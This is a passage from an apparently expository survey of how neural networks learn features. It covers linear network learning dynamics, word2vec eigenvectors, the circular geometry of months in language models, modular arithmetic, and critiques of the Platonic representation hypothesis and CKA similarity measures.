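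Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley gave an example in the same year. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had repeatedly chosen the variants they liked to evolve small networks that turn pixel positions into pictures. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks by gradient descent to produce the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical at every pixel, so the functions agreed on practically all inputs that matter, but the networks differed inside. In the evolved network for a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. In the trained one, changing single weights mostly distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. The researchers call the trained network's representation fractured, meaning that it splits up things that belong together, and entangled, meaning that it mixes things that should be separate.

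The evolved networks came from an unusual process in which people rewarded interesting variations over many generations, and it is unclear how much of the example applies to large models trained on large datasets. The example also depends on looking at individual weights. Changing some combination of many weights might open the mouth in the trained network as well. The tangent kernel is unaffected by rotations of the weights, so it does not distinguish control by one weight from control by a combination of a thousand.

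An account based only on the function a network computes cannot determine the weights inside it. This applies to the average gradient outer product (AGOP) of a whole network with respect to its input, which uses only the gradients of f. In the network that adds the positive parts of x₁ and x₂, multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function and the AGOP unchanged, but it changes the first layer's Gram matrix from the identity to diag(100, 1). No formula that predicts this matrix from the AGOP alone can be right for both networks. Weight decay would favor the original, where the squares of the first unit's two weights add up to 2, over the scaled version, where they add up to about 100. A formula for the first layer therefore has to use the training rule as well as the function.

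## Does the kernel account explain why networks learn the features they do?

A kernel that requires the finished weights does not explain why a network learned to group photographs of cats together. For example, if the kernel is the inner product of the network's activations, saying that it gives the photographs a high similarity only restates that the network groups them together, because a high inner product is what "grouping them together" means.

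An explanation has to start from what exists before training: the architecture, the data, the loss, the learning rule and the initial weights. Simon and colleagues similarly allow a theory to assume something about the trained weights for a while, but they think somebody should eventually derive that assumption from first principles. A good explanation should also predict how the features would differ if the data were different.

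The best reply to the charge of circularity is that some theories, such as those of Bordelon and Pehlevan and of Lauditi and colleagues, calculate the kernel in advance for very wide networks. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory, the kernel helps drive the changes in the hidden units, so it is more than a summary. But its final shape still comes from the data and labels used in the calculation, so an explanation that uses the kernel has to start from them.

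### Linear networks learn strong patterns first

The classic example of such a derivation uses a network with no nonlinear functions. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies the network y = W₂W₁x, which has one hidden layer. A single matrix could compute anything this network can, but the network's training is nonlinear because the gradient for each weight matrix contains the other matrix.

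If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, training depends on the data only through the matrix Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ, which records how outputs go with inputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes,

Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ = Σ_α s_α u_α v_αᵀ,

where v_α is a pattern over the inputs, u_α is the pattern over the outputs that goes with it, and s_α is the strength of the mode.

In a simple example, the inputs are a dog, a cat, a bus and a car, each with its own input unit. The outputs are ten properties, each coded as +½ or −½. Nine of them, such as breathing, separate the animals from the vehicles. The tenth, being large for one's kind, separates the dog and the bus from the cat and the car. This gives two modes, category with strength 3 and size with strength 1.

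From suitably aligned initial weights, the modes do not interact. Write a for the strength of a mode's connection into the hidden layer and b for the strength of its connection out. Then

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

If a and b start out equal, the product u = ab, which measures how much of the mode the network has learned, follows the S-shaped curve

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

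where u₀ is its initial value. It reaches half its final size at about t = ln(s/u₀)/2s. With u₀ equal to one millionth, that is time 2.5 for category and 6.9 for size. The ratio approaches 3 as u₀ shrinks, so a mode three times as strong takes about a third of the time.

The hidden layer's representation kernel follows directly. The similarity of inputs i and j is Σ_α u_α(t) v_α(i) v_α(j).

| Pair | Similarity at time 4 | Similarity at the end |
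|---|---|---|
| Dog and itself | 0.75 | 1 |
| Dog and cat | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Dog and bus | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Dog and car | −0.75 | −1 |

At time 4 the network represents the dog and the cat almost identically, and it distinguishes them only later. Anyone with the list of properties could have worked out this table before training. They could also have predicted that if nine properties depended on size and one on category, the network would at first represent the dog and the bus almost identically.

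So the kernel is the result of the calculation here. The representations of the dog and the cat become similar because the two share nine properties, and early because those properties form a strong mode. The modes can occupy any set of perpendicular directions in the hidden layer, so the theory can't predict what any single hidden unit will respond to, and a kernel is about as much as it could predict.

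Saxe and colleagues tested their curves on 32 inputs with 1,000 properties generated by a branching tree. Linear networks with small random weights followed the curves fairly closely. So did a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, although the researchers warned that its agreement probably depends on the task.

How quickly a network learns each feature depends on its initial weights as well as the data. If a starts at 10 and b at 0, for instance, the network is in the lazy regime. Then u approaches its final value at a rate of about 100 for both modes, and the network learns size as quickly as category. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) connects the lazy and rich regimes with exact solutions for linear networks.

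### Word vectors and word counts

A similar calculation works for word2vec, a method widely used on real text. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2013. It gives each word a vector, and training raises the inner product of the vectors for words that occur near each other and lowers it for random pairs.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified the loss in two ways. They approximated it for small inner products and reweighted it so that every pair of words counts equally. Up to constants, the loss then becomes

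‖WWᵀ − M‖², with M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j)).

Each row of W is a word's vector, so WWᵀ is the representation kernel of the vocabulary. P_ij is how often words i and j occur together, and P_iP_j is how often they would do so by chance. M_ij is 0 when the two words occur together as often as they would by chance, 1 when they do so three times as often, and −2 when they never do.

The vectors have far fewer entries than the vocabulary has words, so WWᵀ cannot match M exactly. The best match keeps the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. When training starts from small random weights, the model learns these eigenvectors one at a time, from largest eigenvalue to smallest, each along the same S-shaped curve. The argument for random weights is not yet a full proof, but it agrees well with experiments.

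The team trained 200-entry vectors for 10,000 words on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. The words closest to the first three eigenvectors were typical of biography, government and geography. By the hundredth eigenvector, the closest words had no recognisable topic in common. The team also tested the vectors on analogies, such as whether king − man + woman lands near queen.

| Method | Analogies correct |
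|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% |
| Leading eigenvectors of M, no training | 66.3% |
| Same procedure with log(P_ij/P_iP_j) | 8.4% |

The matrix in the last row, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the exact optimum of word2vec's loss when the vectors have enough dimensions. It does badly here because its values go to minus infinity for words that never occur together, and those pairs dominate a least-squares fit. Both matrices come from the same word counts, so the counts alone do not determine the features, which also depend on the loss and the course of training.

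This derivation gives a kernel a larger role than any other derivation in this area, because the target of training is a table of similarities that exists before the network does. But the table consists of word counts, and calling it a kernel adds nothing to the derivation, which requires only the counts and the loss.

The eigenvectors also explain analogies. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) assumes that each word has several yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or male, and that each attribute slightly changes which words appear nearby. Each leading eigenvector then encodes a single attribute. An eigenvector for a combination of attributes has an eigenvalue proportional to the product of their strengths, so if single attributes have strengths of 0.3, a pair has only 0.09. An embedding that keeps the leading eigenvectors is therefore close to a sum with one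 term per attribute, so subtracting "man" from "king" leaves the royal part.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar mathematics to models that predict the next word. In its simplified model, a suitably weighted squared loss makes the network learn all the components at the same time. The order of learning therefore depends on both the loss and the text.

### Why the months form a circle

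Large language models represent the months as points on a circle and historical years as points along a curve, and a linear map can recover a city's latitude and longitude from its representation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces all three patterns to the matrix M.

How often two months appear together in text depends mostly on the interval between them. For example, January and February appear together about as often as November and December. The part of M that covers the months is therefore roughly circulant, like the matrices from modular arithmetic, and its eigenvectors are waves. The slowest wave completes one cycle per year and has the largest eigenvalue. This wave has a sine and a cosine version, and plotting one against the other places the months on a circle.

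The theory also predicts the sizes of the faster waves. If the association between months decays exponentially with the interval, and the calendar runs from −1 to 1, the wave with n cycles per year has an amplitude proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ is the decay length. For σ = 1, which is six months, the second wave is about half as large as the first. These faster waves bend the circle into further dimensions. Years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives them an open curve.

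A more demanding test deleted every count of two months occurring together and recomputed 1,000-entry vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order because many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which appears near December, and "beach", which appears near August. Deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries of M, whereas the eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

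This is much better evidence than a resemblance between two plots, because the theory explains which changes to the text leave the circle intact. A kernel measured in the trained model would have shown that January is close to February in both cases, but not that words like "ski" could be responsible.

The proofs cover only word vectors. Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shapes with those measured in large language models and found good agreement. These models also adjust their representations to context, which word vectors cannot do. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer. Nobody has derived this effect from word counts.

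*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory from intervals to arbitrary symmetries. In Bach's chorales, for example, transposing or inverting the chords has little effect on how often they occur together. This symmetry accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in the co-occurrence statistics and predicts the geometry of the chord vectors.

### Waves in arithmetic and edges in images

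Symmetry also explains part of what networks learn in modular arithmetic, where the numbers form a circle, as the months do. For the months, each frequency has its own eigenvalue, but in the usual encoding of modular arithmetic, all frequencies start with the same eigenvalue. The kernel therefore doesn't explain why individual hidden units in trained networks tend to respond to a single frequency.

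Depen Morwani and colleagues offered a reason in 2023 that involves no kernel. A very weak penalty on the weights pushes a classifier towards the largest margin, meaning the largest gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the best wrong one, for weights of a given size. If a hidden unit adds a weight u(a) for the first number to a weight v(b) for the second and squares the sum, the result includes the product u(a)v(b). The unit passes this result to each answer c with a weight w(c). Averaged over all problems, its contribution to the correct answer is a sum with one term for each frequency. If the phases of that frequency's waves in u, v and w match, the term is the product of their sizes.

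Suppose u, v and w each have a total squared size of 1. A unit with a single frequency then scores 1 · 1 · 1 = 1. A unit that splits its weights evenly between two frequencies scores 2 · (1/√2)³, or about 0.71, so the highest-scoring units use one frequency each.

The theorem also shows that the best network as a whole uses every frequency. This matches the one-hidden-layer network in Lin's experiments, whose kernel showed nearly all of the waves, but not the transformer, which relied on two frequencies. The theorem uses a variant of ordinary weight decay and describes the optimum without proving that training reaches it.

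In 2025, Daniel Kunin and colleagues proposed that a network with tiny initial weights learns in rounds. Inactive units slowly turn towards the direction that would most reduce the remaining error, until one becomes active and grows quickly. The error drops, and the other units then turn towards reducing the error that remains. For modular addition, this account predicts that the network first learns the frequencies that are strongest in the encoding of its inputs, much as a linear network learns its strongest modes first. Simon and colleagues list this work and Morwani's among the few solvable models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights, and note that no unified framework for such models has emerged.

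The best-known learned features in images are edge detectors. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that edge detectors can arise from the statistics of natural photographs, without labels or a classifier. They looked for patterns whose weighted sums could rebuild small image patches with most weights close to zero. The resulting patterns were short edges, each with its own position and orientation.

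Correlations between pairs of pixels would not have been enough to find the edges, because they depend mainly on how far apart the pixels are, so their eigenvectors are again waves that extend across the whole patch. Turning waves into edges mostly requires a change of coordinates, and the preference for small weights determines which coordinates the network learns. If a patch contains one of two possible edges, its description in terms of the edges is (1, 0). After a rotation by 45 degrees, it is (0.71, 0.71). The kernel is the same for both descriptions, but the absolute values add up to 1 in the first and 1.41 in the second, so a penalty on their sum favours the edges.

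It is less clear that convolutional networks learn edge detectors for this reason, since ordinary training includes no such penalty on their activations. Simon and colleagues cite edge detectors as a case where a prediction from neuroscience holds suspiciously well in deep learning. But Beaglehole and colleagues also obtained edge-like patterns from a learned patch metric. Because more than one method produces edges, finding them in a network does not show what caused them.

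### A sudden turn towards one direction

In 2024, Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel studied a nonlinear network whose target depends mainly on one direction of the input. They found a threshold beyond which some hidden units align with that direction. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) built a simpler theory on this work in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*. Like Lauditi and colleagues, they add noise when training their two-layer network, and they treat each hidden unit as responding to the average of all the others.

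In the theory, weight decay and a penalty on large activations keep the units small and pointing in all directions, while any correlation with the labels pulls them towards the target. With too few examples, the regularization outweighs this pull and no unit aligns with the target. Past a critical number of examples, the units align abruptly. In the lazy infinite-width limit, the pull on each unit vanishes, and regression with the fixed kernel improves smoothly as examples are added, without a threshold.

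For comparison, networks of 512 ReLU units had to learn the parity of a few of their input bits. With 100 training examples, hardly any unit correlated with the target. With 1,000, a few units correlated strongly with it, and most stayed near their starting point.

The simple theory predicted roughly when this would happen, but greatly underestimated how much the networks improved afterwards. Göring and colleagues attribute the gap to a feedback loop. Units that happen to start slightly better aligned receive larger updates, which align them further. As these units fit the labels, the remaining error shrinks, leaving the other units little to learn from. The theory matched the measured error curves once it allowed each input coordinate to have its own typical weight size.

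The fixed kernel gives the wrong learning curve for these networks. A kernel measured after training adds up the contributions of all units, so we cannot tell from it whether the change came from a few specialised units or many slightly aligned ones. This theory relies mostly on that difference to explain which features the networks learn.

### Do different networks converge on one kernel?

If data statistics determine the kernel, different networks trained on data from the same world should end up with similar kernels. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that kernels become more similar as networks become more capable, even when one network processes images and another text.

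Their theoretical argument is close to the one for word vectors. It assumes an idealised world of discrete events, which every network observes without losing information. A network that learns to distinguish events that occur together from random pairs then ends up with the kernel

K(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / P(a)P(b)) + constant,

which is the pointwise mutual information again. The probabilities belong to the events, so it makes no difference whether the network sees pictures or reads descriptions of them. As an illustration, Huh and colleagues derived representations of colours from co-occurrences in images and in text, and the two were roughly the same. Here too the statistics do the explaining, and the shared kernel is what they explain.

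Similar kernels alone are weak evidence for this account, because the theory of the lazy regime showed that two very wide networks with the same architecture have nearly the same kernel before any training. Similarity also seemed to rise with capability, which was stronger evidence, but that trend depends on how one measures similarity.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure of similarity between networks. It works like the kernel alignment of an earlier section, but compares the Gram matrices of two networks instead of comparing one with the labels. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wider networks get higher scores even if they have nothing in common. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors with d independent, normally distributed entries, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). With n = 1,024, that is 0.5 for d = 1,024 and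 0.89 for d = 8,192. Real activations vary mainly along fewer than d directions, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

Depth inflates the scores further, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 and 32 layers require 384 comparisons, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that each image goes with the wrong caption, and repeating the whole analysis many times. They counted only the part of a score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, rescaled so that the maximum is still 1. If the 95th percentile is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

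They applied this to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, using 1,024 captioned images. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between similarity and the language model's performance.

| Measure of similarity | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
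| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Better language models agree more with vision models about which inputs are neighbours, but there is little evidence that the kernels as a whole converge. Even among close neighbours, the models did not agree on the distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore replace the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge only on which inputs are neighbours.

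This is less than the idealised argument predicts. Adding a constant to every kernel value does not change the distances, so networks with the same PMI kernel should agree on all of them. The argument may still be sound, because these models do not meet its assumptions. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and many of the models learned from tasks other than telling true pairs from random ones.

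Agreement about neighbours also depends on the number of inputs. Among 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent, and two models may agree on them just by placing dogs near dogs. With a million images, the ten nearest are the closest 0.001 per cent, so the models must agree about much finer details. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extends the comparison to collections of that size. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) avoids a fixed number of neighbours by measuring how highly the nearest neighbour in one network ranks in the other.

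Philosophers have questioned what the networks would be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot literally converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity in how two systems organise information does not settle what their representations are about. This second objection would apply to a shared kernel even if the measurements were perfect, because a kernel contains only relations among inputs.

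Gröger and colleagues think the main open question is why different networks give the same inputs similar neighbours but differ in the overall geometry of their representations. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* studies convergence by starting from the data. It constructs artificial languages that share the upper levels of a grammar but differ in the lower ones, as two human languages might express the same kinds of meaning in different words. If successive layers of a network encode the successive steps of a standard inference algorithm for such grammars, one can calculate the representations exactly, compare them across languages, and derive the similarity between networks from the grammar the languages share.
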